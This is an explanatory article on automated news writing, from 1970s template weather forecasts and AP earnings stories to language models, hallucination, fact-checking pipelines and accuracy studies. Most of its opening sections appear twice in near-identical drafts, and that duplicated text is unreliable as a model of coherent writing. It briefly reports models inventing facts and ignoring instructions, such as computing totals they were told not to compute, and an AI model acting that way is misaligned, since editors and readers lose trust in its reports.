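# News written by language models and its use for disinformation

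## What automatic news writing is and how it began

Automatic news writing is the production of news reports by software that, once people have set it up, turns incoming facts into finished text with little or no further help. *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016) calls this automated journalism and traces it back almost half a century. For most of that time, the software filled blanks in sentences that people had written in advance. Since about 2020, automatic news writing has also included the use of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word part. A language model can write a weather forecast or a match report, but it can just as easily write a story about something that never happened. The subject therefore now includes propaganda, although it began with weather forecasts and baseball statistics.

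### Why weather, markets and sport came first

The older method suits short, routine reports of recurring events, such as weather forecasts, company earnings and match results. It needs structured data, meaning facts in labelled fields, like a table of temperatures or a baseball box score. Graefe's rule of thumb is that the facts must be able to be saved in a spreadsheet. A city council meeting produces no such data, but weather services, financial data firms and sports leagues already keep and check it.

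These stories also follow the same form each time. A company announces its profit every quarter, and readers want to know whether it beat the analysts' forecast. An editor can decide on the wording once and reuse it for thousands of companies.

Speed is another reason to automate, though it matters much more in some fields than in others. Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg pull figures out of press releases and insert them into ready-made alerts because their clients trade on the news. "You can't compete if you don't automate," a Reuters editor told Graefe. The people who automated weather forecasts mostly wanted to spare forecasters some clerical work. In minor-league baseball, where nobody needed results within seconds, the attraction was the volume of stories.

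### Template systems, from forecasts to earnings

A template system is software that uses fixed rules to choose among sentences people wrote in advance, then inserts data into them. A template can be as plain as "[party/candidate] got [number] votes in [place]", an example from a Finnish election program given in *News Automation* (Lindén, Tuulonen and colleagues, 2019). The rule that decides which sentence to use is usually more interesting.

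Bob Glahn, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service), published computer-worded forecasts in 1970. According to *The Early Years* (Dallavalle, 2015), his program ranked numerical predictions of temperature, wind, cloud and rain by importance, then built a message from roughly 80 stock phrases, including punctuation. It covered four cities and only the current day. Some forecasters saw it as a threat because they considered writing the forecast the final part of their job. By October 1975, experimental computer-worded forecasts were available for 20 US cities, according to the agency notice *Computer-Worded Forecasts* (1975).

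A Canadian system from the same decade is small enough to show in full. *Experimental Algorithm for Automated Extended Period Forecasts* (Raddatz and Bullas, 1977) describes a program for southern Manitoba that received each day's high, low and chance of precipitation and chose a phrase as follows.

| Chance of precipitation | Low above 0°C | Low below 0°C, high above | High below 0°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
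| Under 50% | Fair weather | Fair weather | Fair weather |
| 50% to under 75% | Showers likely | Showers or flurries likely | Flurries likely |
| 75% or more | Rain likely | Rain or snow likely | Snow likely |

A second rule handled temperature. For the first day of the outlook, the program compared the high with the seasonal normal and counted anything within 2°C as "near normal". For later days, it compared the high with the previous day's. In one sample run on simulated data, the high rises from −7°C on Thursday to −1°C on Friday, and Friday has a 75% chance of precipitation. The program prints "Snow likely" because Friday's high is below freezing and the chance of precipitation is in the top band, then completes the forecast with "Milder" because the high has risen by six degrees.

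In the top row of the table, even a 49% chance of rain is reported as "Fair weather". Raddatz and Bullas took that cutoff from the Canadian forecasters' manual. It was still a choice, though a considered one, and the program would apply it every day without explanation. They counted this consistency as a benefit, but they left a human forecaster in charge of the final wording.

In 2009 students at Northwestern University built StatsMonkey, which wrote baseball recaps from online results and grew into the company Narrative Science. The Los Angeles Times had been covering only about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 homicides in its county each year. Graefe reports that from 2010 the paper used coroner's data to generate a short item on every one. Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, then applied the idea to earthquakes with Quakebot, a program that takes an alert from the US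 Geological Survey, fills in a template with the magnitude, place, time and depth, and leaves a draft for an editor to publish.

Quakebot became famous on March 17, 2014, when an earthquake woke Schwencke at about 6:25 a.m. He told Slate (2014) that he found the story waiting, glanced over it and published it within about three minutes. Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014) reports that the paper published three minutes before the Los Angeles Daily News. The post matched the alert, though it included a slightly odd detail, the distance to Sacramento (348 miles). It gave the magnitude as 4.7, while later stories gave 4.4. By noon, human writers and editors had updated it 71 times.

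The Associated Press, an American news agency, ran the largest of these projects. In July 2014 it began generating company earnings stories with Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights. Reporters had been writing about 300 such stories a quarter. By 2015 the quarterly total was about 3,500, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, and Lindén and colleagues later put it at 4,400.

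Most of the work was turning a reporter's judgment into numerical rules. An experienced business reporter knows roughly when a company has missed its forecast badly, but Wordsmith needed exact ranges for a "large" and a "small" gap. Those ranges determined the choice of words and whether the miss went into the headline. The BBC had the same problem with its automated coverage of the 2019 British election. A BBC manager explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Deconstructing stories* (2024) that a win by fifty votes is narrow and a win by fifty percent of the vote is enormous, but somebody has to set the boundaries in between.

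Editors at the agency checked every earnings story in the first quarter, then let most of them go out unread. An agency executive told Graefe that the share of stories with errors had fallen from about 7% to about 1%. The editor who oversaw corrections agreed that the rate had dropped but declined to give Nieman Reports exact numbers. Some of the remaining errors were large. In July 2015 the system reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when an investor's holding had more than doubled in value. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the incoming data ignored the split. Because the price had roughly doubled before the split, dividing it by seven left it at about two-sevenths of the old figure, an apparent fall of 71%. The program calculated correctly from the data it received, but it had no rule for stopping and alerting a person when a number was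 implausible.

In 2016 the agency extended the method to sport, covering more than 10,000 minor-league baseball games a year, involving 142 teams (Mullin, 2016). It had routinely covered some of these leagues until 2006. In its advisory on *Minor League Baseball Recaps*, the agency promised sports editors recaps of 150 to 225 words, each ending with a line disclosing the automation.

In Britain, RADAR (Reporters and Data and Robots), a joint venture of the Press Association and the start-up Urbs Media, applied the method to local news. Its journalists write a template around a national dataset, such as hospital statistics, and software produces a version for each area. Lindén and colleagues write that RADAR aimed to produce a handful of stories a day, each in 200 to 400 local versions. The trade article *AI-powered journalism* reports that the service produced 50,000 stories in three months.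 Each story was still built from sentences a journalist had written. In October 2024, Columbia Journalism Review still described newsroom automation as mostly this kind of template-filling.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, without a stock of sentences or a table of cutoffs. During training, a computer has the model predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the prediction slightly. To write, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next word or word part, then picks one, usually from among the more likely candidates. It adds that to the text and repeats the process.

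After the words "Shares closed up", a model will give high probability to a number and then to "percent", because many market reports use that wording. If the correct figure appears earlier in the text, the model will probably copy it. If the figure is missing and was not learned in training, the model will still produce a number, probably a plausible one. This is usually called a hallucination, a statement by a model that neither its input nor the facts support.

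A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to start from, and it may include instructions, data and examples. Gordon (2024), in *Automated Text Weather Forecasts and Large Language Models*, shows one for weather. The data part lists each hour's temperature, cloud, wind and chance of rain. The instructions, in ordinary English, are to use only the data supplied, write so that a 12-year-old would understand, and finish with the high and the low. On the chance of rain, Gordon only advises the model to mention percentages rarely. The prompt sets no 50% threshold, so the decision that Raddatz and Bullas put in a table, where anyone could read it and object, now happens inside the model.

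Until 2020, getting a language model to do a particular job well typically meant retraining it on thousands of examples of that job. That year, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that a few examples in the prompt could often replace the retraining. One of their tests was writing news. When they gave GPT-3 only the first sentence of an article, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and produced replies. So they put three complete news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth. GPT-3 then reliably wrote the fourth article, at about 200 words, and readers could barely tell such articles from ones written by people.

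GPT-3 wrote news stories from a title and subtitle, without hand-written rules for what a news story looks like. For one story, the headline was that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split. GPT-3 produced a name for the breakaway denomination, a history of earlier divisions and several quotations credited to The Washington Post. None of this was in the title or subtitle, and the model had no access to reporting on the event.

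I think this matters more than the gain in fluency, if one is interested in disinformation.

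## What automatic news writing is and how it began

Automatic news writing is the production of news reports by software that, once set up, turns incoming facts into text with little or no human help. *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016) calls the practice automated journalism and traces it back almost half a century. For most of that time it meant filling blanks in sentences that people had written in advance. Since about 2020 it has also meant using language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word part. The subject began with weather forecasts and baseball statistics, but it now includes propaganda because a language model can write about an event that never happened as easily as it can write a forecast or a match report.

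### Why weather, markets and sport came first

The older method suits short, routine reports of recurring events whose facts come mostly as data, such as weather forecasts, company earnings and match results. The data must be structured, meaning that it sits in labelled fields, as in a table of temperatures or a baseball box score. Graefe's rule of thumb is that you need to be able to save it in a spreadsheet. Weather services, financial data firms and sports leagues already keep such tables, but a city council meeting doesn't produce one.

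These stories also follow the same form each time. Every quarter, a company announces its profit and readers want to know whether it beat the analysts' forecast. An editor can write the wording once and reuse it for thousands of companies.

Speed is another reason to automate, though it matters much more in some fields than in others. Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg automatically pull figures from press releases into ready-made alerts because their clients pay for speed. "You can't compete if you don't automate," a Thomson Reuters editor told Graefe. The people who automated weather forecasts mostly wanted to spare forecasters some clerical work. In minor-league baseball, the attraction was the volume of stories, since hardly anyone needed the results within seconds.

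### Template systems, from forecasts to earnings

A template system is software that uses fixed rules to choose sentences people wrote in advance and inserts data into them. A single template can be very plain. *News Automation* (Lindén, Tuulonen and colleagues, 2019) gives one from a Finnish election program: "[party/candidate] got [number] votes in [place]". The rule for choosing a sentence is usually more interesting than the sentence itself.

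Bob Glahn, a meteorologist at what is now the US National Weather Service, published examples of computer-worded forecasts in 1970. According to *The Early Years* (Dallavalle, 2015), his program ranked numerical predictions of temperature, wind, cloud and rain by importance, then built a message from roughly 80 stock phrases, including punctuation. The forecasts covered four cities and only the current day. Some forecasters felt threatened because they saw writing the forecast as the final step of their job. By October 1975, experimental forecasts like these were available for 20 US cities, according to the agency notice *Computer-Worded Forecasts* (1975).

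*Experimental Algorithm for Automated Extended Period Forecasts* (Raddatz and Bullas, 1977) describes a program for southern Manitoba, Canada, that is small enough to show almost in full. For each day, the program received the high and low temperatures and the chance of precipitation, and chose a phrase as follows.

| Chance of precipitation | Low above 0°C | Low below 0°C, high above | High below 0°C |
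| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | Fair weather | Fair weather | Fair weather |
| 50% to under 75% | Showers likely | Showers or flurries likely | Flurries likely |
| 75% or more | Rain likely | Rain or snow likely | Snow likely |

A second rule handled temperature. For the first day of the outlook, the program compared the high with the seasonal normal, and anything within 2°C counted as "near normal". For later days, it compared the temperature with the previous day's. In one sample run on simulated data, Thursday's high was −7°C, and Friday had a high of −1°C, a low of −7°C and a 75% chance of precipitation. The program's entire forecast for Friday was "Snow likely", because the high was below freezing and the chance of precipitation was in the top band, and "Milder", because the high had risen by six degrees.

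In the top row of the table, a 49% chance of rain comes out as "Fair weather". Raddatz and Bullas took that cutoff from the Canadian forecasters' manual, so it was a considered choice, but the program would apply it every day without explanation. They counted this consistency as a benefit, and they left a human forecaster in charge of the final wording.

Newsrooms did the same decades later. In 2009, students at Northwestern University began work on StatsMonkey, which wrote baseball recaps from online results and grew into the company Narrative Science. The Los Angeles Times had covered only about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 homicides a year in its county in its print edition. From 2010, Graefe reports, the paper used coroner's data to generate a short online item on every one. Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, then applied the idea to earthquakes. His program, Quakebot,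 takes an alert from the US Geological Survey, fills in a template with the magnitude, place, time and depth, and leaves a draft for an editor to publish.

Quakebot became famous on March 17, 2014, when an earthquake woke Schwencke shortly before 6:30 a.m. He told Slate (2014) that he found the story already written, glanced over it and had it online within about three minutes. Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014) reports that the Los Angeles Times published three minutes before the Los Angeles Daily News. The post was serviceable but a little odd, because it included the distance to Sacramento (348 miles). It gave the magnitude as 4.7, while later stories gave 4.4. By noon, human writers and editors had updated the post 71 times.

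The best-known of these projects began in July 2014, when the Associated Press, the American news agency, started generating company earnings stories with Wordsmith, a program from the firm Automated Insights. Its staff had been writing about 300 such stories a quarter. By 2015 the quarterly total was about 3,500, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, and Lindén and colleagues later put it at 4,400.

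Much of the work was turning a reporter's judgment into numerical rules. An experienced business reporter has a loose sense of when a company has missed its forecast badly. Wordsmith needed exact ranges for a large and a small gap, and those ranges helped determine the choice of words and whether the miss went into the headline. The BBC had the same problem with its automated coverage of the 2019 British election. A BBC manager explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Deconstructing stories* (2024) that a win by fifty votes is narrow and a win by fifty percent of the votes is enormous, but somebody has to set the boundaries in between.

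Editors at the Associated Press checked every earnings story in the first quarter and later let most of them go out unread. An agency executive told Graefe that the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%. The editor who oversaw corrections agreed that the rate had dropped but declined to give Nieman Reports exact numbers. Some of the remaining errors were large. In July 2015 the system reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when their value had more than doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the incoming data did not account for the split. A price that doubles and is then divided by seven ends at two-sevenths of its old level, which looks like a 71% fall. The system's arithmetic was correct, but nobody had written a rule to hold back a story when a number looked absurd.

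The Associated Press then turned to sport, and in 2016 it extended the method to more than 10,000 minor-league baseball games a year, involving 142 teams (Mullin, 2016). In its *Minor League Baseball Recaps* advisory, the agency promised sports editors 150 to 225 words a game, with a line at the end of each recap disclosing the automation.

In Britain, RADAR (Reporters and Data and Robots), a joint venture of the Press Association and the company Urbs Media, applied the method to local news. Its journalists write the sentences of a template around a national dataset, such as health service statistics, and software produces a version for each area. Lindén and colleagues write that RADAR aimed to produce a handful of stories a day, each in 200 to 400 local versions. The trade article *AI-powered journalism* credits the service with 50,000 stories in three months. As late as October 2024, Columbia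 Journalism Review described newsroom automation as mostly filling in templates this way, though its interviews dated from 2020 and 2021.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes by predicting one word or word part at a time, without a stock of sentences or a table of cutoffs. During training, it predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text. A computer compares each prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the prediction slightly. To write, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next word or word part, then picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates. It adds that to the text and repeats the process.

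After the words "Shares closed up", a model will give high probability to a number and then to "percent", because many market reports run that way. The model will probably copy the right figure if it appears earlier in the text. Otherwise, it can still produce a plausible number. Such a result is usually called a hallucination, meaning a statement by a model that neither its input nor the facts support.

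A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to start from. It may contain instructions, data and examples. Gordon (2024) shows a prompt for weather forecasts in *Automated Text Weather Forecasts and Large Language Models*. The data covers each hour's temperature, sky, wind and chance of rain. The instructions, in ordinary English, are to use only the data supplied, write so that a 12-year-old would understand, and finish with the high and the low. The only instruction about the chance of rain is to mention percentages rarely. The prompt sets no 50% threshold, so the decision that Raddatz and Bullas put in a table, where anyone could read it and object, now happens inside the model.

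Before 2020, getting a language model to do a particular job well typically meant retraining it on thousands of examples of that job. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could sometimes do a job after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. One of the tests was writing news. When GPT-3 was given only a first sentence, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies. The researchers therefore put three complete news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth. GPT-3 then reliably wrote the fourth, at about 200 words, and readers could barely tell such articles from human ones.

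GPT-3 wrote news stories without anyone having written rules for what a news story looks like. Under a headline announcing that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split, it produced a name for the breakaway denomination, a history of earlier divisions and several quotations credited to The Washington Post. None of this was in the title or subtitle it was given, and it had no access to the facts behind them.

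Language models can write news without structured data, which matters more for disinformation than their greater fluency. Template systems need data to fill in, so Graefe could write in 2016 that automation was impossible for topics without structured data. That limit looked like a weakness, but it also kept the software tied to events that somebody had recorded. GPT-3 could write an article from a headline, whether or not the headline was true.

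### Four things that are easy to confuse

Some automatic reports are accurate. In January 2015 the Associated Press's system correctly reported that Apple had earned $3.06 a share in the quarter, against an average forecast of $2.60. The story appeared minutes after Apple released its results.

An accidental error is a false report that nobody intended. In 2017 Quakebot, a program used by the Los Angeles Times, reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. A staff member at the California Institute of Technology had set off a new alert while correcting the old record, according to LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925*. GIJN (2017), the site of a network of investigative journalists, attributes the mistake to the Geological Survey instead. In both accounts, Quakebot passed on the information it received.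 The paper retracted the story almost at once.

A report can also be true and one-sided. Every story has a frame, the selection and emphasis that make one reading of an event stand out. Framing need not be political. Graefe, for example, imagines software that recaps one match enthusiastically for the winners' fans and sympathetically for the losers'. Slant is framing that consistently favours one political side. Suppose two outlets report Apple's profit, and one adds a paragraph on low wages at Apple's suppliers while the other adds one on the pensions that depend on its shares. If each outlet makes the equivalent choice every day, both are slanted, even though every sentence they publish may be true.

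Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. For example, a person who had bet against Apple's shares might publish a story they knew to be false, saying that the company had lost money that quarter, on a website made to look like a newspaper's. Misinformation is a broader term for false or misleading content, whatever the intent, so the 1925 earthquake story was misinformation but not disinformation.

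These categories are not always easy to separate. A slanted report that leaves out enough will mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. Intent separates disinformation from a mistake, so one of two identical stories can be disinformation and the other a mistake. Telling them apart requires finding out who published each one and what they knew.

### Which evidence answers which question

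Researchers, journalists and companies have approached machine-written news in several ways. These approaches produce different kinds of evidence, and people can easily use one kind to answer a question that requires another.

- Technical tests feed data to a system and compare the resulting text with the data. They can answer how faithfully it reports facts already in its input.
- Audits of newspapers look for machine-written passages in published articles. They can answer how much of such text papers print and, where the auditors also check facts, how accurate it is.
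- Tests of models consist of asking for slanted or false stories and recording the output. They can answer what a given model will write on request.
- Strategic argument works from costs and incentives. It can answer what a propagandist would stand to gain from cheaper text, if the assumptions hold.
- Experiments on readers can answer whether people recognise machine-written news and whether it changes what they believe, at least under the conditions of the experiment.
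- Counts of websites can answer how many sites publish machine-written text as news. The size of their audience is a separate question.
- Case reports describe influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. They can answer what real operators have done with language models, in the cases that somebody caught.

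## How weather, market and match data become stories

In a well-built system for routine news, the language model does only the writing. Ordinary software fetches the data, does the arithmetic and checks the finished text, and an editor may read the story before it goes out. The system's reliability depends largely on these other steps, because a model can turn wrong or missing facts into a story that reads as smoothly as a correct one.

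### From a data feed to a finished story

Suppose a fictional company, Merrowby Lighting, publishes its third-quarter results. Revenue is $412 million, up from $380 million a year earlier, and profit is $31 million, down from $36 million.

A program first has to notice that the results are out. ZenML's *Automated Data Journalism Platform Using LLMs for Real-time News Generation* (2024) describes how a news site called Realtime handles this. Most data providers send no alert when they publish something new, so Realtime's software queries each source regularly, compares the answer with the previous one and passes on whatever has changed. It also converts everything into one format, so that the later steps can treat opinion polls, economic indicators and sports odds alike. (ZenML sells software for running AI systems, and its account is second-hand, with few numbers.)

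Next, ordinary code works out the changes. Revenue has risen by 32 on a base of 380, which is 8.4%, and profit has fallen by 5 on a base of 36, which is 13.9%. A language model could attempt these sums, but it would predict the digits instead of calculating them. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which reports work from autumn 2023, tested this approach on share prices. A Python program turned each trading day into a sentence giving the closing price and the percentage changes in price and volume, so the model only had to copy the numbers. The summaries contained no invented figures. They covered only six companies, which is a small sample, but using code for the sums takes very little work.

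The same step checks for records. A weather system can compare today's high with every earlier high for the date. With only two quarters on file, there isn't enough data to establish whether Merrowby's $412 million is a record, so the story shouldn't call it one.

In a template system, people decide in advance what is newsworthy. An Associated Press executive said in an interview for an academic study, summarised by Columbia Journalism Review, that the agency worked backwards from the story it wanted, through branches for earnings that go up, go down or stay flat. If revenue and profit can each do any of the three, there are nine combinations to plan for. Realtime's software ranks its stories by the size of the change, how recent it is and how many related headlines have appeared. Under a rule like that, Merrowby's profit would probably lead the story, since it moved further than revenue.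 Whoever writes the ranking rule is making an editorial choice, much as the Canadian forecasters did when they set the cutoff for "Fair weather" at 50%.

The chosen facts go into the prompt, which for Merrowby might contain this table.

| | This quarter | A year earlier | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $412m | $380m | up 8.4% |
| Profit | $31m | $36m | down 13.9% |

The instructions could be to write two or three sentences, use only these facts and give no reason for any change. Realtime's prompts also include recent news articles related to the data, and GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model it used, tended to write headlines that attributed changes in the numbers to events in the news, so the site's developers had to explicitly forbid such claims. According to ZenML, they also got better results from several small requests than from one large one.

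After the model writes the story, the system checks it. Code can look up every number in the source data. Realtime also sends the text back to a model to look for unsupported causes, bad arithmetic and confusion between percent and percentage points. A model could easily make the last mistake in a story about Merrowby. The company's profit was 9.5% of revenue a year ago and is 7.5% now, so its margin has fallen by about two percentage points, or about 21%, and "margins fell 2%" would be wrong. Realtime's model also marks which data point or article a passage is based on, and the website makes those marks clickable so that readers can check the claim.

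Finally, the system publishes the story or sends it to an editor. A simple rule could send an editor any story in which a figure has changed by more than 50%. Under that rule, the system would publish Merrowby's results without review, but an editor would have seen the Associated Press's false report of a 71% fall in Netflix shares before it was published.

### One set of results, written three ways

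A template for this combination of results, with revenue up and profit down, might produce the following.

> Merrowby Lighting reported third-quarter revenue of $412 million, up 8.4% from $380 million a year earlier. Profit fell 13.9% to $31 million, from $36 million.

A language model that received the same table might write this.

> Merrowby Lighting's third-quarter revenue rose 8.4% from a year earlier to $412 million, but its profit fell 13.9% to $31 million.

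The model's version is a little better because its first sentence shows how the two results fit together. A template could do that too, but only if somebody had written a sentence for that case. The wording still needs care, because "sold more lamps" would have sounded just as natural but the data wouldn't support it. The company might have sold fewer lamps at higher prices.

The next version has three things wrong with it.

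> Merrowby Lighting's third-quarter revenue climbed 8.4% to $421 million. Profit rose 13.9% to $31 million, helped by strong demand for its outdoor lamps.

The story swaps two digits in the revenue figure, gives the wrong direction for the change in profit, and mentions outdoor lamps, which aren't in the data. The simplest automatic check looks in the table for each number in the story (8.4, 421, 13.9 and 31). It flags 421 and passes the rest. A stronger check identifies which measure each number belongs to and whether the sentence describes that measure as rising or falling.

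| Error | Are all the numbers in the data? | Do measure and direction match too? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue of "$421 million" | Caught | Caught |
| Profit "rose" | Missed | Caught |
| "Strong demand for its outdoor lamps" | Missed | Missed |

The simple check would also pass "profit was $36 million", because 36 is in the table as last year's profit. The stronger check would catch this, but it has to interpret sentences, so it can also make mistakes. Neither can test the claim about outdoor lamps, because the claim contains no number and the table has no field for causes. A person could spot it, and so could a second model told to list every stated reason that is missing from the input, though that model's judgment could be wrong.

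Omissions are even harder to detect this way. A story that reported only the 8.4% rise in revenue would pass every check in the table but give an investor the wrong idea of how Merrowby was doing.

### When the model has only a headline

If the prompt contains no table, just the headline "Merrowby profit falls despite higher sales", the model can still write the story, as GPT-3 did with the Methodist headline. But the checking program will have nothing to compare the story's figures and quotations with. Telling the model to use only true facts doesn't help much, because it has been given none beyond the headline. A model that can search the web might find the real results, but the quality of the story then depends on the data it finds.

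Juárez Gambino, García Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Approach to Automated News Generation Using Large Language Models*, tested how source material affects the news articles a language model writes in Spanish. Their system takes a place, a date and some keywords, then searches the feeds of three Mexican newspapers for articles on the same event. They tried it on 20 events. When the model received only the place, date and keywords, its articles tended to contain invented or inaccurate details. When it received every article the search returned, its articles were often inconsistent and sometimes contained inventions, probably because the sources conflicted or were only loosely related. When a person chose which sources to pass on, the articles were accurate and coherent. The researchers didn't count how often these problems occurred, so the comparison shows the direction of the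 effect but not its size.

In a further test, the researchers counted errors in articles by five models, each of which wrote 20 from selected source material. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, performed best overall. Four of its 20 articles contained inaccurate information about places, dates or people, although the researchers had instructed it not to hallucinate.

Even that count depends on what counts as an error. One input was a short item about Diego Maradona's heirs, who planned to sue to stop the auction of a trophy he received after the 1986 World Cup. GPT-4o-mini added that Maradona had died in November 2020, which is true and came from its training. It also wrote that the auction had attracted significant market interest and that the heirs would probably file the suit within days. Neither claim was in the input. Juárez Gambino and colleagues counted the article as accurate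 and its additions as a merit, though a news editor would want to know the source of those additions.

### Why word-overlap scores miss factual errors

Researchers long graded machine-written text by comparing it with a human-written version. The best-known score, BLEU, measures how many of the machine's words and short runs of words also appear in the human text. It is automatic and takes little computation, but it is a poor guide to whether a story is true.

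A word-overlap score can rank a false sentence above a true one because it gives the verb no more weight than any other word. Suppose the human reporter wrote of Merrowby, "Profit fell 13.9% to $31 million". The false sentence "Profit rose 13.9% to $31 million" shares five of its six words with the original, while the true sentence "Earnings dropped by $5 million" shares only "million".

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush found the same thing on a large scale with basketball. They assembled RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 professionally written game summaries, each paired with a box score, and trained several neural networks to write such summaries. For comparison, they built a crude template system with an opening sentence, one sentence for each of the six top scorers and a standard ending. They trained a separate program to pull claims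 out of a story, such as "Miami Heat, 95 points", and compare them with the box score.

By this measure, 99.3% of the template system's facts were correct, compared with 71.8% for the best network. But the network scored higher on BLEU, with 14.5 to the template system's 6.8. One sample of the network's text contained the same season record for both teams and a claim that the Rockets had out-rebounded the Rockets, 49 to 49. It later described a Rockets home win, although its first sentence described a Rockets loss in Salt Lake City.

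The fact-checking program was a great improvement on BLEU, but it identified only about 60% of the box-score facts in a text. It also looked only for numbers and a few other values, so it missed other kinds of claims. For example, the template system ended every story by saying that one team's next game would be "at home against the Dallas Mavericks" and that the other would travel to play the Bulls. This was presumably false for nearly every game in the collection, but the program did not penalize it.

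The networks made up some facts because of the summaries they had learned to imitate. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) points out that the human-written RotoWire summaries contain facts absent from the box score, such as details of the schedule. The reporters knew these facts, but the network was given only the box score, so it learned to mention a team's next opponent without having the information to identify it.

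### How accurate the models have become

The first tests of general-purpose language models on this kind of work were discouraging. For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected new data from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024, so that the models could not have seen it in training. The data covered five subjects, including weather and ice hockey, with 100 test cases each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three 7-billion-parameter open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) wrote a paragraph for every case. The prompt told them to include only what they could derive from the data. A hundred paid annotators then marked the errors.

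Between 76% and 86% of the open models' texts contained at least one error, depending on the model, compared with 60% to 75% for GPT-3.5. Weather was the worst subject, with an average of more than eight errors per forecast. To write a forecast, the model must summarise a long series of numbers by day, and it can easily assign rain to the wrong day. The models also guessed units when the data omitted them, which is harmless for a temperature that can only be in Celsius but risky for a wind speed that could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second. When Kasner and Dušek put a sample text in the prompt without its data in preliminary trials, the models copied names from the sample into their own stories.

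Newer models do better on such data, according to *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of slides from ÚFAL, the Prague institute where Kasner and Dušek did their study. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) reran the benchmark with larger and more recent models, including a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the texts for errors.

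Song and colleagues greatly reduced small models' errors without making the models larger. They trained them on texts that large models had written from the kinds of data in the benchmark. On two of the five subjects, the small models did better than a much larger model trained on other data, and on the other three they did about as well. A model can also make fewer errors by writing less, so the researchers checked how much of the data the texts covered and found that the improvement did not come from leaving things out.

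The best recent scores come from a simpler task. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open models between one and nine facts at a time and asked for one or a few sentences. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in four languages. An AI judge scored them from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input, and the two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96. Those two models invented content in under 1% of their texts and reversed a relation, the equivalent of swapping the winner and the loser, about as rarely. The smallest model averaged 3.49. Faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts rose, and an ordinary match report contains far more than nine.

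The study's main purpose was to test whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. This matters to newsrooms because news is often surprising. Kochelka and colleagues therefore altered many of the facts. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, wrote the correct year, 1620, although it had been told to preserve every value exactly. Such cases were rare, and altered facts lowered the score by only 0.05 points on average. A good model will therefore usually report a surprising result as given, but it will usually also reproduce a typing error in the data.

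Longer stories from messier data are much harder to write accurately. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) asked two open models with about 70 billion parameters each to summarise basketball games from play-by-play logs, which list more than 450 events per game. Each model summarised 30 games from three layouts of the same data, for a total of 180 summaries. One of the researchers checked every summary by hand, taking 30 to 60 minutes on each, and marked 3,312 errors.

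The layout of the log greatly affected the number of errors. Given the log as the statistics website had published it, with descriptions such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft", the models made six to seven errors per 100 words. A table with separate columns for player, action and score reduced this to about three. JSON, a format that labels every item and groups related items, reduced it to just over two, even though it made the input more than five times as long. At that rate, a summary of 400 to 500 words still contained roughly ten errors. Most were wrong numbers, names or descriptions of what happened, though some were matters of taste, such as calling a play "pivotal".

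Many of the wrong numbers were sums. One summary gave LeBron James and Anthony Davis a combined 63 points instead of 77, and another reported a 10–0 run that never happened. Sundararajan and colleagues had told the models not to calculate players' totals, but one, Llama-3.1-70B, did so anyway. A few lines of ordinary code would have produced the right totals. The test therefore measures how models perform when they have to do the second and third steps of the pipeline as well as the writing. It is weaker evidence of how the same models would perform with a finished list of facts.

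In other errors, the models tended to substitute something more familiar. In one case, both models credited LeBron James with baskets that his less famous teammate Dalton Knecht had scored. Checking only the numbers would not have caught this mistake.

### Market reports and their causes

In finance, readers want to know why a price moved, which price data alone doesn't show. In *AI Analyst*, a study from the bank J.P. Morgan, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) had five models write reports on a year of daily prices for indices such as the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225. Financial experts scored a sample from 1 to 5. For short reports on real data, OpenAI's GPT-4o received 5.0 for fluency but 3.83 for consistency with the data, so a reader couldn't have judged the facts by the quality of the prose.

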